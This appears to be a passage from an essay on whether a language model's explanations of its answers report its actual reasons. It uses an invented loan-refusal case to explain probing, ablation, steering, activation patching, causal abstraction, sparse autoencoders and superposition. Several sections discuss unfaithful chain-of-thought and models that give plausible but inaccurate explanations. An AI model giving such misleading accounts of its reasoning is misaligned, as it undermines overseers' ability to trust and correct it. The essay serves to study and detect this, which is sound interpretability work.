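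Researchers can use probes to make ablation more selective. They train a probe to detect one property, remove the direction in the activations that the probe relies on, train another probe on what remains, and repeat until new probes can't detect the property. If the model then does worse at its task, it was probably using that property. Elazar and colleagues tried a test of this kind in 2021 and, according to Tiwari and colleagues, found that a probe's accuracy need not match how much the model depends on the information.

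Steering adds a direction to a model's activations instead of removing one. Researchers find a direction v associated with some content, often by subtracting the model's average activations on one set of texts from its average on another. They then replace the activations h with h + αv, where α sets the strength. If a larger α makes refusals more likely, the direction gives some control over refusals.

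But steering is weak evidence of why the model gave an earlier answer. Adding a strong "this applicant is a fraudster" direction might make the model refuse almost anyone, even if fraud had nothing to do with why it refused Ruth. Joshi and colleagues add that a steering direction may mix several concepts, and that changing an answer by steering doesn't show that the model normally uses that direction to reach it.

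Activation patching comes closer to what a self-explanation requires. It replaces one of the model's internal states with the state the model would have had on another input. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the method as three runs.

1. In the source run, give the model one input and save its activations.
2. In the starting run, give it a different input and record its scores for the possible answers.
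3. In the patched run, give it the second input again, but replace the chosen activations with the saved ones and let the model finish.

For the loan, let D be the model's score for "refuse" minus its score for "approve". These are the raw scores, called logits, that the model turns into probabilities. The effect of a patch is

D(patched) − D(starting).

To compare patches, researchers often divide this by the whole difference between the two inputs:

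[D(patched) − D(starting)] ÷ [D(source) − D(starting)].

A result of 0 means the patch had no effect, and a result of 1 means it had as much effect as changing the entire input.

A patch tests the effect of whatever differs between the two inputs, since everything they share stays the same. Patching between "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" tests the effect of the landmark, while patching between an English sentence and its Italian translation tests the effect of the language.

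### Ruth's refusal

Omar has also applied for a loan. He earns £60,000, lives in a different postcode from Ruth and has smaller debts. Suppose researchers have found the model's internal states that represent income and postcode, and they copy each of these from the run on Omar's application into the run on Ruth's. All the figures are invented.

| Run | D | Change from Ruth's run | Share of the whole difference |
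|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth's application | 2.0 | – | – |
| Omar's application | −3.0 | −5.0 | 1.00 |
| Ruth's, with Omar's income state | −0.5 | −2.5 | 0.50 |
| Ruth's, with Omar's postcode state | 1.8 | −0.2 | 0.04 |

With Omar's income state in place of her own, the model approves Ruth, but with his postcode state it still refuses her almost as firmly as before. Income therefore caused the refusal, and postcode did not, unless another part of the network compensated when the postcode state changed.

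Now suppose the model tells Ruth, "I refused because of your postcode." Under the restricted reading, an explanation can omit some things, but this one would be false because it names a consideration that the model did not act on, even if the model has a belief about where Ruth lives.

The explanation "I refused because your income is low" passes the patching test, but it could still be false on the restricted reading, because the income state might not be an attitude. A simple loan classifier could produce the same patching results. Patching can show that a stated reason played no part in the answer, but it can't show by itself that a cause was a reason.

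The 0.2 shift in the postcode test isn't evidence that the postcode mattered if swapping something irrelevant, such as the date on the form, also moves D by 0.2. If irrelevant swaps have almost no effect, the postcode made a small contribution, but Ruth would have received the same answer without it. The same state could decide the outcome for another applicant whose D is 0.1.

Researchers have good reason to measure D as well as count changed answers. When several states each contribute a little, a count credits only the one that happens to push D past zero. Probabilities can also mislead. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a score may raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. But D can mislead too, because a patch that merely damages the model tends to even out the scores and bring D towards zero. In Ruth's case, D fell past zero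 to −0.5, which is harder to explain as damage.

The direction of the swap also matters. Putting Omar's income state into Ruth's run tests whether her own income state was necessary for her refusal, while putting hers into his run tests whether a low income is enough for a refusal. Suppose the model refuses only people with both a low income and large debts. Ruth would then be approved with Omar's income state, but Omar wouldn't be refused with hers, because his debts are small. Ruth's income could still be one of the model's reasons for refusing her, since people often act on considerations that would not have been enough alone.

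Joshi and colleagues are more cautious about what patching establishes. An average effect over many prompts shows that changing some state can shift the output, but not that this state is *the* mechanism or that a particular answer would have been different without it. To show that about a particular answer, researchers need to say what they hold fixed and what they put in the state's place.

This difficulty is easier to handle for language models than for people. Nobody can rerun the morning of the man with the umbrella without his promise, but researchers can rerun Ruth's application with the same text and weights and change one state. The result still depends on what the state is replaced with. An income of £60,000 gets her approved, but one of £19,000 might not, so "because your income is low" means low compared with some other income.

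### Acting through its content

Even a large effect doesn't show that the model refused Ruth because of what the state represents. Davidson's climber let go because his thought unnerved him, and a state in a network could also affect an answer in a way unrelated to what the state represents. Perhaps any unfamiliar activations in that place would have changed the answer from "refuse" to "approve".

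One check is to try several incomes. Suppose states from applicants who earn £18,500, £30,000, £45,000 and £60,000 give values for D of 1.9, 1.2, 0.3 and −0.5. The answer then varies with income, as expected if the model uses the state as information about income. If all four gave −0.5, including the one from someone who earns almost the same as Ruth, the swap itself would be the more likely cause.

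Another check is to vary the size of the loan, which changes how much the income should matter. An income of £18,000 is a poor basis for borrowing £50,000 but ample for borrowing £300. If the model treats the state as information about what Ruth can afford, the same swap should affect its answer much less when the loan is tiny. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) sets a similar requirement for representations, that what a system does with a state must depend on what the state is about.

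Tiwari and colleagues found an effect that fits the content. When they removed 16 features that mattered to both the probe and the model, 86 of 800 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed the other way. The features seem to have carried evidence for "True", since general damage would be less likely to push the answers so consistently in one direction. Removing them didn't make the model honest, though, because its accuracy did not rise.

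Swapping in Omar's state also makes the model wrong about Ruth's income, which it treats as £60,000 although her application still lists £18,000. According to the mainstream theories that Millière and Buckner summarise, a state represents something only if it carries information about it, influences behaviour in a way that suits the task, and can misrepresent it. *Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects the last requirement. Both sides can still accept the swap as evidence, because an answer based on the false income rather than the true one shows which state the model relied on.

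### When an account matches a network

The tests so far have each covered one state. But a self-explanation may describe several steps, and two explanations may fit all of a model's past answers. Suppose nearly everyone in the bank's files with a low income lives in one of ten postcodes. Then the explanations "it refuses people who can't afford the repayments" and "it refuses people from those postcodes" would predict almost the same decisions.

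Causal abstraction can tell such accounts apart. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues present it in *Causal Abstraction* (2023) as a common framework for patching, ablation, steering and several related methods.

1. Write the account as a small program with named variables, such as "can afford the repayments".
2. Match each variable to some part of the network's activations.
3. Choose two inputs, an original o and an alternative c. Run the program on o, but give one variable, A, the value it has on c.
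4. Do the same in the network. Run it on o, but give the matching activations, F, the values they have on c.
5. Compare the two answers, and repeat for other inputs and variables.

The account passes on a pair of inputs if

network's answer to o with F from c = program's answer to o with A from c.

If this holds for every pair and every variable, the program is an abstraction of the network under that matching. In practice, researchers report the proportion of cases in which it holds, called interchange intervention accuracy.

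The postcode account fails on Ruth and Omar. The program answers "approve" when its postcode variable takes Omar's value, but the network, with D at 1.8, answers "refuse" when its postcode state takes that value. The two accounts could agree about every applicant in the bank's files and still give different answers after a swap.

Causal abstraction also gives a more precise version of the lenient unrestricted reading, which allows summaries. The explanation "I estimated the size of the sum and worked out the last digit separately" describes a program with two variables, which researchers could test by swapping the internal states that match those variables. This test isn't enough for the restricted reading, because a state can match a variable perfectly without being an attitude. Even if a program matches, another might match equally well.

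### Beer, coffee and tea

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) tested a detailed account of this kind. They gave Llama-3-70B-Instruct short stories in which two characters each fill a container. In one story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model has to say what a character believes is in a container, or answer "unknown" if the character can't know. It was right 95.7 per cent of the time on stories that didn't mention whether the characters could see each other, and the researchers then studied only the stories it got right.

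On their account, the model doesn't simply carry the word "coffee" from the story to the answer.

1. It marks each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind.
2. At the position of each drink, it stores the marks of the character and container that go with that drink.
3. When the question is about Carla and the cup, it uses their marks to find the mark of the right drink, which is "second".
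4. It uses that mark to go back to the story and get the drink itself, "coffee".

The researchers call each return to earlier text a lookback.

To test the last step, the researchers paired each story with another that reversed the order of the characters and containers and used different drinks. In the new story, Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea. For 80 pairs, they copied the activations at the final position, just before the answer, from the run on the new story into the run on the original, one layer at a time.

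If the copied activations contained the drink, the answer should have changed from "coffee" to "tea". After layer 56, it did in nearly every pair. If they contained only the mark "first", the model should have looked up the first drink in the original story and answered "beer". Between layers 34 and 52, it did in nearly every pair.

"Beer" is not the correct answer to either story. Damaging the model or copying the new answer across would be unlikely to produce it so regularly, but we would expect it if the state works as "the first drink". The experiment therefore tests the state's content as well as its effect. The researchers could even limit the swap to 20 of 8,192 dimensions for the mark and 33 for the drink.

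The account is less complete for stories with a sentence about whether one character can see the other. Swapping that sentence could change the model's answer from "unknown" to a drink, but the researchers could not determine exactly what information the model retrieves when it looks back at the sentence. They found the same general pattern in the larger Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, but did not run the narrower tests on it. On another set of stories, they found similar steps in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, but in different directions of its activations. So a direction found on one set of texts may be the wrong place to intervene for another set.

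The study is about characters' beliefs, and nobody asked the model to explain its answers. But suppose it had said, "Carla believes the cup contains coffee because she put coffee in it." The swaps support the claim that a link between Carla, the cup and the coffee moved the answer. The explanation leaves out the marks "first" and "second", but this is probably acceptable under the restricted reading because the model seems to use them only to find the drink. To show that the link is itself one of the model's beliefs, researchers would also need to find the model using it for other purposes, such as working out who should wash the cup.

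### Reasons in writing

A chain of thought avoids much of this difficulty. Its steps are separate from one another and from the answer, anyone can read them, and the model takes them in as input before it answers. Researchers can change a step by editing the text, without first finding the right activations. These properties make written steps the strongest candidates for a model's reasons, provided the model uses them.

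In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues tested whether a model's answer depends on the reasoning it writes out. They cut the reasoning short and asked for the answer at once, which is a form of ablation. They also inserted mistakes into the reasoning, which is closer to patching. They paraphrased it to check whether the exact wording mattered, and replaced it with meaningless filler to check whether the model benefited only from the extra computation that more text allows. Models relied heavily on the reasoning in some tasks and largely ignored it in others. On most tasks, larger and more capable models produced less faithful reasoning.

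Those models are now several generations old, but later work also finds that written reasoning sometimes matters and sometimes doesn't. In the examples that Lindsey and colleagues traced in 2025, it mattered for the square root but not for the cosine. The agents in the 2026 study of the gap between belief and action tended to follow reasoning that researchers had swapped in. Researchers can run a finer test on the additions written out column by column, because they can change a single carry.

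Edits to a model's written reasoning can be hard to interpret. Suppose the model writes, "She earns £18,000 and the repayments come to £9,000 a year, so refuse," and someone changes £18,000 to £60,000 and removes the verdict. If the model now approves the loan, it has used the written figure. If it still refuses, the refusal may have been fixed before it wrote anything, or it may have used the £18,000 still in the application. To separate these explanations, researchers could remove the income from the application and leave it only in the edited reasoning. If the model still refuses, the written income is probably not moving the answer.

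Cutting and editing can also give different results for the same answer. The model might refuse Ruth even with no written reasoning, yet approve her when the reasoning is edited to support approval. The original refusal then didn't depend on the written steps, so a researcher who only edited them would overstate their importance. The steps can still change the answer, which a researcher would miss by only cutting them. Even if the refusal passes both tests, something the model never wrote down may have shaped the reasoning. For example, a dislike of Ruth's postcode may have led the model to look harder at her income.

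## Where causal tests fail in distributed computation

The tests on Ruth's loan application were based on the assumption that researchers could find separate states for her income and postcode and change either without disturbing the other. This assumption is doubtful if the model's computation is distributed, meaning that many parts each contribute a little to many contents and no part carries just one. There may then be no income state to swap. Philosophers debated this problem in a network with four hidden units long before language models existed.

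### Alice and the sixteen propositions

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, start from the common-sense view of beliefs and desires. On this view, beliefs must be functionally discrete, so that someone can gain or lose one at a time. Henry can wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Beliefs must also be semantically interpretable, which means that each has a content and has its effects because of that content. People who think that snow in the mountains will delay the train, and hear that it is snowing there, usually come to expect a late train. Finally, beliefs must be causally effective, in that they help produce other attitudes and, eventually, behaviour.

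Like the man with the umbrella, Alice has two reasons to act. She wants to go to her office to send some e-mail and to talk to her research assistant, who she thinks will be there. Common sense allows that only the wish to talk to the assistant moved her this time, even though the wish to send e-mail might have taken her there if she had had nothing to discuss. Ramsey and colleagues say that common sense treats the question of which desire moved her as an empirical one. The restricted reading assumes that such questions have answers. If they have none for a language model, no fact makes an explanation that names one of two available reasons right or wrong.

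To show how a memory might fail these demands, Ramsey and colleagues trained a small network to judge sixteen propositions, ten true (such as "Dogs have fur") and six false (such as "Fish have fleas"). The network had 16 input units, which received each proposition as a string of ones and zeros, four hidden units and one output unit. Training stopped when the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. If each unit connects to every unit in the next layer, the whole memory consists of 73 numbers (68 weights and 5 biases). The network also generalized a little, accepting "Cats have legs" and rejecting "Cats have scales", though neither was in its training set.

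Each weight in this network helps store many propositions, and each proposition depends on many weights, so no part of the network is the belief that dogs have fur. The researchers then trained a second network on the same sixteen propositions and one more, "Fish have eggs". Adding a proposition to a card index would add one card, but the two networks differed in many places throughout, and nobody could identify which differences stored the new proposition.

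Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, sets out the argument in four steps.

1. The network has no discrete parts that we can interpret as representing single propositions.
2. So we cannot plausibly say that the representation of a particular proposition plays a causal role in the network's computation.
3. Common sense says that particular beliefs do play causal roles in particular episodes.
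4. So if the best models of human thinking are networks of this kind, common-sense psychology is false.

Ramsey and colleagues drew a stronger conclusion, that there would be no beliefs at all, just as there turned out to be no phlogiston. They argued only that this would follow if the networks were good models, and only for networks offered as accounts of thinking itself, not of the machinery that carries it out. One can always doubt that a network is a good model of human thinking, but this doubt doesn't arise for a language model, because the network isn't a model of anything else. One can still say that its weights are only the machinery, and that something more orderly runs on them.

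### Is a spread-out belief an idle one?

Egan thinks the argument fails at its second step, because a representation can be spread over many units and still have effects, much as a crowd can push over a fence that no member could move alone. Ramsey and colleagues would have to show that distributed representations have no effects, and they don't try to. Egan also says that a single cause in one science can look like an arbitrary collection of parts in a lower-level science. Her example, the gene for sickle-cell anaemia, is a poor one because biochemists had known for decades which small change in haemoglobin causes the disease, but her general point doesn't depend on it.

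Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit give a better example. Someone heats a sealed flask of water until it boils, and the glass cracks. A few particular molecules cracked it, but we can still correctly say that the flask cracked because the water was boiling. The boiling ensured that some molecules or other would hit the glass hard enough, and if those few had missed, others would have cracked it. Jackson and Pettit call this a program explanation, because a computer program likewise ensures that some electrical events or other will produce the result. A belief could explain an answer in this way, whichever units carried it.

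This gives beliefs a causal role again, but it doesn't help with Alice's case. Her wish to send e-mail also ensured that something would take her to the office. If ensuring this were enough to explain the trip, both her desires would explain it, including the one she didn't act on.

Andy Clark proposed a way to tell which beliefs caused an action without having to find a separate part of the network for each one. By his test, a belief caused an action if the agent would not have acted without it. Someone who sees a car crash and dials 999, the British emergency number, would not have dialled without the belief that there had been a crash, but would still have dialled without the belief that cats have fur.

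Stich, in *Do True Believers Exist?*, replies with a story about Inspector Clouseau. A butler says he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes the hotel is closed for the season and the train no longer runs, so he infers that the butler is lying. Suppose he inferred this only from his belief about the train. Without that belief, he might well have remembered that the hotel was closed and reached the same conclusion. By Clark's test, the belief about the train would then not be the cause, although in the story it was. Stich points out that such cases are ordinary, since people often have several beliefs that would each lead to the same conclusion.

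Clark and Paul Smolensky also answered another part of the argument, the claim that the networks that store "Dogs have fur" have nothing in common that a scientist could use, and form only "a chaotically disjunctive set". Clark thought Ramsey and colleagues were looking at the wrong level. NETtalk, a 1980s network that learned to pronounce written English, ended up with different weights when its designers trained it from different random starts. But the activity patterns in its hidden units fell into similar groups each time, such as vowels and consonants. Smolensky looked for the shared property in the weights. All the weight settings under which a network accepts "Dogs have fur" form a region in the space of possible settings, which a scientist can describe mathematically even though no single weight marks it.

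These replies make it reasonable to think that a network can have a belief that isn't visible in any one unit. They are less help in determining which of two beliefs was at work on a given occasion. Forster and Saidel addressed that harder question by building what Egan describes as a very simple distributed network, in which one can add or delete a single representation. Critics answered that nothing in this network was both discrete and truly distributed.

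The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another reply, that the networks in the original argument are too weak to explain even short-term memory, so nothing about human thinking follows from them. Language models make this reply less reassuring, because they can use information from earlier in a long text and do far more than judge sixteen propositions, yet their weights are no easier to interpret.

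### Features as the hidden code

Ramsey and colleagues conceded in 1990 that their network might contain a discrete code nobody had noticed, and that finding one would seriously undermine their argument. They left it to their critics to show that such a code was likely. Their concession matters more now than it did then.

Sparse autoencoders are a tool for finding one. As Chalmers describes it, a sparse autoencoder is a two-layer network that takes in a model's activations and learns to reproduce them. On the way, the activations have to pass through a middle layer in which most units are at zero. The autoencoder therefore has to describe each state of the model using a few active units from a large stock. Each unit has its own direction d in the model's activations, and a state h comes out as roughly

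h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

where b is a constant and almost all of the strengths f are zero. In Claude 3 Sonnet, Chalmers reports, just over half of London's 32 boroughs seem to have units of their own.

This weakens an objection from Ramsey and colleagues. Some critics had suggested that the belief that dogs have fur is the pattern in the hidden units when the network receives that proposition. Ramsey and colleagues replied that a network has only one pattern at a time, which is gone a moment later, whereas a person has many beliefs, which last for years. But one pattern can be the sum of many features, as the formula shows. And a state does not have to last for years to be the reason for an answer. Egan sees no need for a single account of beliefs that are not in use and beliefs that are active in a particular episode.

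Features meet two of the three requirements fairly well. Researchers can interpret many of them, though mostly as concepts rather than whole propositions. Many are also causally effective. For example, replacing a model's Texas features with California features changed which capital it named.

Sparse autoencoder features do less well on discreteness. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting points. With about 131,000 units on part of Llama 3 8B, only roughly 30 per cent of the features were shared across starting points. So whether a model has a separate feature for low income may depend partly on the autoencoder used. The missing borough features call for similar caution, since their absence doesn't show that Claude 3 Sonnet had no information about those boroughs.

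*Semantic Bayesian World Models* (2026), a position paper, takes a view close to the one from 1990, arguing that language models store knowledge as statistical association between strings, so their beliefs "cannot be isolated and updated individually". Taken literally, this is too strong, since researchers could usually, though not always, edit one fact in GPT-J without disturbing unrelated ones. A language model's contents seem to be partly separable, and causal tests go wrong where the separation is incomplete.

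### Contents that share the same units

The best-known reason for incomplete separation is superposition. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, describe it as the hypothesis that a network represents features as directions almost at right angles to each other. This lets a layer represent more features than it has neurons.

Elhage and colleagues (2022) showed how this can come about in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Their network had to squeeze five numbers, x, into two and then recover all five:

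x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

W compresses the five numbers, Wᵀ approximately reconstructs them, and ReLU turns negative results into zero. When all five numbers were usually active, the network represented only the two most important ones. It represented all five when each was zero 90 per cent of the time, using directions that pointed to the corners of a pentagon. The overlap between these directions caused little error because two of the numbers were seldom active together.

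The overlap matters in an ablation because erasing one content's direction also removes part of any content whose direction overlaps with it. Neighbouring corners of a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, and non-neighbouring corners are 144 degrees apart. If a state carries only one content and researchers erase the direction of another, the fraction of the first that survives along its own direction is 1 − cos²θ, where θ is the angle between the two directions.

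- For neighbours, 1 − 0.309² ≈ 0.90.
- For the others, 1 − 0.809² ≈ 0.35.

If these contents were Ruth's income and her postcode, represented by directions 144 degrees apart, erasing the postcode direction would also remove about two thirds of the income signal. The model might then approve her, and the researchers would wrongly conclude that her postcode had influenced the original decision.

Real models have thousands of dimensions, so any two directions can be much closer to a right angle. They also represent many more contents, and small overlaps can add up. A more careful experiment would subtract only as much of the postcode as the state contains, which is none in this example. But the state has a large component along the postcode direction because of the overlap, so researchers can't determine the right amount from that component alone. They need an accurate dictionary of all the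 contents that share the space.

### Backups

Superposition can make an idle content look like a cause. Ablation can also make a real cause look idle.

Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They found three attention heads that copy the name "Mary" to the end of the sentence. When they knocked out all three, the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" fell by only about 5 per cent, because other heads that had been doing little began to copy the name.

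McGrath and colleagues (2023) found the same kind of compensation in a model with 7 billion parameters, and called it *The Hydra Effect*. They gave the model prompts about facts and measured how strongly each layer's own output pushed towards the answer, and how far the answer's score fell when they ablated that layer. Without compensation, ablating a layer that pushed strongly should have lowered the score a lot. Often it didn't, because a later attention layer made up part of the loss. This happened even though the model was trained without dropout, a method that encourages spare capacity by switching off units at random.

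Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads in several families of models on ordinary text. Repair was common but incomplete, and it varied a good deal from prompt to prompt, sometimes overshooting. They traced part of the repair, up to about 30 per cent of a head's direct effect, to the way a model rescales its final activations to a standard size before turning them into scores. Removing a head's output can make these activations smaller, and the rescaling then enlarges whatever remains.

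A head that begins to copy "Mary" because another has stopped resembles Clouseau's belief about the hotel, which was ready but unused. The rescaling, however, enlarges what is left without bringing in a second consideration. Both processes make an ablation look harmless, so a small effect doesn't show that the model had another reason in reserve.

Networks allow a better test than Clark had for people, because researchers can ablate one component while holding its backup fixed. Suppose one head adds 2.0 to D, the model's preference for its answer, and a backup adds nothing while that head works but 1.8 when it fails. Ablating the head alone lowers D by only 0.2. If researchers also hold the backup at its original zero, D falls by the full 2.0. Nobody can remove Clouseau's belief about the train while holding his memory of the hotel fixed, but doing so would give the right answer in his case.

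Choosing which parts of the network to freeze is difficult because a head's normal effect also travels through later parts, and freezing those would hide it. Researchers therefore have to know which later parts carry the effect and which only compensate when it is missing. They may be able to find this out for a sentence about Mary and John, but in a long answer about a medical test, the same part could easily do both.

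### When no part matters much

A model may also reach its answer through so many small contributions that no single one makes a difference. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined how several language models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-J, do short sums, and found no general procedure. Fewer than 2 per cent of the neurons in a layer did most of the computation, and most of these followed simple rules of thumb. For 226 − 68, one neuron might respond because the result lies in a certain range, and another because one of the numbers does. Each raises the scores of the answers that fit its pattern, and the model answers 158 because that number fits the most patterns. When the researchers switched off the neurons that followed a particular rule, the model did worse on the sums that the rule covered than on others.

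This is similar to the two pathways that Claude 3.5 Haiku used for 36 + 59, but with many more contributors. Suppose twenty heuristics each add 0.25 to D, and the rest of the model subtracts 3, so D is 2. Removing any one heuristic lowers D to 1.75 and leaves the answer unchanged. Researchers would have to remove nine to flip the answer. Testing the heuristics one at a time would therefore not show that the answer depends on them collectively.

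On Davies's account, tacit knowledge requires a common cause behind a whole pattern of answers, so a model like this doesn't have even tacit knowledge of how to subtract. At most, it has tacit knowledge of many small regularities. For sums, this isn't a problem for the restricted reading, since the heuristics are poor candidates for attitudes and the model need not mention them when it explains its answer.

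A loan decision is a more troubling case. A model might refuse a loan because of many slight tendencies, such as one against part-time work, one against recent moves and one against round figures. An explanation that mentioned only part-time work would name something that made no difference by itself, while one that mentioned none of the tendencies would leave out everything that together led to the refusal. The restricted reading can't easily excuse that omission, because "she works part-time" is the sort of consideration a loan officer might act on.

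### Two sufficient reasons or one joint reason

A natural response is to divide the credit among the parts, often with Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in game theory in 1953. A part's Shapley value is the average of what it adds across every order in which the parts could be added. In a simple case, however, two quite different sets of reasons get the same scores.

Two hypothetical loan models both refuse Ruth, who has a low income and large debts. The first refuses anyone with either problem, while the second refuses only people with both. In each model, researchers can keep the internal state for Ruth's income or replace it with that of a wealthy applicant, and they can do the same for her debts. The outcome v is 1 if the model refuses and 0 if it approves.

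| What the researchers keep | Either is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Income only | 1 | 0 |
| Debts only | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

An ablation starts from the bottom row. In the first model, replacing only Ruth's income or only her debts doesn't change the refusal, so a researcher who tests them one at a time might conclude that neither contributed to it. In the second model, replacing either one gets her approved, so each looks like the whole cause.

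With two parts there are two orders. Income comes first in one and second in the other, so its Shapley value is

½ × [v(income) − v(neither)] + ½ × [v(both) − v(debts)].

In the first model this is ½ × (1 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 1) = ½. In the second it is ½ × (0 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 0) = ½. By symmetry, debts also get ½ in both models. The scores are identical, although the first model has two sufficient reasons and the second has one joint reason.

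The difference would matter to Ruth because if she pays off her debts and applies again, the second model will approve her and the first will refuse her. She couldn't know which result to expect if she were told only that income and debts counted equally.

The information is in the table, and the averaging throws it away. One way to keep it is to calculate the interaction:

v(both) − v(income) − v(debts) + v(neither)

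The interaction between two parts is −1 when either is enough and +1 when both are needed. It is easy to measure for two parts, but a table of every combination of the twenty heuristics would have 1,048,576 rows, so researchers test a sample of combinations and may miss the ones that matter.

Even a full table can't settle Clouseau's case. Suppose the first model normally refuses on income alone and uses debts only when income gives it no ground for refusal. Its table would be identical to that of a model that uses both every time. To tell them apart, researchers have to look at what happens between input and answer, for instance by holding the debts pathway at its ordinary setting while they change the income. If the refusal disappears, income was causing it. If the refusal remains because debts were already active and sufficient, the model had two operative reasons, and an accurate explanation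 could cite both.

### Several descriptions of one network

The failures so far concern what a given part does, but there can also be more than one way to divide a network into parts.

Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. The networks computed logical functions such as "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Different sequences of steps can compute this function and always give the same answers. For example, a network can check that at least one input is true and then that not both are, or it can check for "the first without the second" and for "the second without the first". In one such network, the researchers found 85 different subnetworks that each reproduced its behaviour perfectly, and most of these could be given many logical interpretations.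 When they started from an algorithm and searched for where the network might implement it, more than one algorithm passed the causal tests, and one algorithm could fit in several places.

Causal abstraction lets researchers choose how to match the variables in an account with a network's activations. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter and colleagues (2025) proved that if this matching can be as complicated as one likes, any algorithm can be matched to any network under fairly mild assumptions. They also tested an algorithm for sentences like the one about Mary and John on untrained language models with random weights. With a flexible enough matching, the swaps had the effect the algorithm predicted 100 per cent of the time.

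That result is less damaging than it sounds, because a matching that can do the whole calculation itself tells us little about the network. Similarly, with a long enough codebook, one can read any message into a page of random letters, but the message is then in the codebook. The usual remedy is to allow only simple matchings, such as linear directions in the activations. This limit needs a justification, because a network may well use some contents in a more complicated form. The restricted reading can justify it in part. On that reading, an attitude has to be available for the model's own use, so the matching should be no more complicated than what the model's later layers can read. This excludes extremely complicated matchings, but probably not all the rivals that Méloux and colleagues found in their tiny networks.

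There is a philosophical dispute about how much this matters. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, hold that the structures a network has learned give an idealised explanation of its behaviour, which they call the ur-explanation. They consider a researcher's account faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the model's activations layer by layer. Reaching the same final answer isn't enough. On this view, two accounts of Ruth's refusal that differ in their middle steps can't both be fully faithful.

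Williams and colleagues think we should judge a way of dividing a network by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention for the purpose at hand. They reject the search for one true decomposition. Similarly, a biologist may study cells, organs or whole animals, and none of these is the only correct level.

Williams and colleagues are probably right about mechanisms in general, but their examples don't help much with reasons. Descriptions of a heart and of its cells are both true and compatible. "It refused her because of her income" and "it refused her because of her postcode" are incompatible when each is offered as the only reason. Accepting descriptions at many levels doesn't require accepting rival descriptions at the same level. A further experiment may also distinguish between rivals that have passed all the tests so far.

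### What is left for a self-explanation to get right

A defender of the restricted reading can respond to these failures in several ways, and all of them have a price.

The mildest response is to credit the model with coarser attitudes. If researchers can't separate a belief about Ruth's income from one about her debts, they might still find that the model treats her as unable to afford the loan. They could swap everything involved at once and see whether the refusal depends on it. But this makes vague explanations too easy to excuse. "You can't afford it" would count as complete, even though Ruth would not learn whether to look for a better job or pay off a credit card. "Because your income is low" would be more precise than the tests support. And in Alice's case, we could say only that she wanted to be at the office, not why.

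Another response is to let reasons come in degrees. People say "partly because" and "mainly because", and this suits a refusal that resulted from twenty small tendencies. Accuracy then also comes in degrees, and someone has to decide how small a contribution must be before an explanation can omit it. Omitting one consideration with 3 per cent of the credit seems safe, but omitting twenty of them would leave out 60 per cent. The two loan models also show that giving each reason's share of the credit isn't enough. A good explanation would also have to describe how the reasons combined, as people often do with a phrase such as "either would have been enough".

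If several descriptions pass every test equally well, it is safer to accept only the parts of a self-explanation that all of them support. Accepting an explanation that agrees with any one of them would let a model choose the most flattering description and still count as accurate. If one description attributes Ruth's refusal to income and another to debts, the model could truthfully say only that it refused her for a financial reason. Accurate explanations may therefore be very uninformative. The unrestricted reading has the same problem unless the explanation lists every activation, because any summary of the process also has to choose a way of dividing it.

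The last response is to accept that, for some answers, there is no fact about which reason operated. Ramsey and colleagues thought this about every belief in their network. For those answers, the restricted reading has no standard for judging whether a stated reason was the model's own. We can still ask, as Choi does, whether the reason would make the answer sensible. An ablation that has no effect is not enough to show that there is no fact, since backups and joint causes can produce the same result when there is one. Even when there is no fact about which reason operated, some stated reasons can be ruled out. There may be no fact about whether Ruth's income or her debts led to the refusal, but still a clear fact that her postcode had nothing to do with it, so a model that told her it had refused because of her postcode would be wrong.

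## Whether the report depends on the state it names

Suppose a bank's language model refuses Ruth a loan, and researchers show by swapping its internal states that her low income affected the decision. When she asks why, the model outputs, "Because your income is low." The explanation is true, but the model may have produced it without using the internal state that led to the refusal. Most people would guess low income, and the model could have produced the same answer from general information about loans in its training data.

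For an explanation to report a reason, the same internal state must affect both the model's answer and its explanation. Ablation and patching can test the effect on the answer. If the state doesn't affect the explanation, the model can still name the right reason by making a sensible guess.

| Income state moved the refusal | Income state affected the explanation | "Because your income is low" is |
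|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | a report of what moved the answer |
| Yes | No | a correct guess |
| No | Yes | a report of a state that the model didn't act on |
| No | No | a wrong guess |

Researchers could test whether the report depends on the income state by changing that state, keeping the word "refuse" in the conversation, and checking whether the model still cites income. If the answer also changed, the model would be explaining an approval, so a different explanation would prove little. Researchers would also have to account for the application, which still lists £18,000, because the model could read that figure again.

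### Preferences that nobody could guess

A guess is hardest to tell from a report when a model's preferences are ordinary. If a model picks the quieter of two washing machines and says that it cares about noise, common sense could explain both the choice and the remark. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, suspect that this is why all but the smallest of their models could describe their own choices better than chance before any special training.

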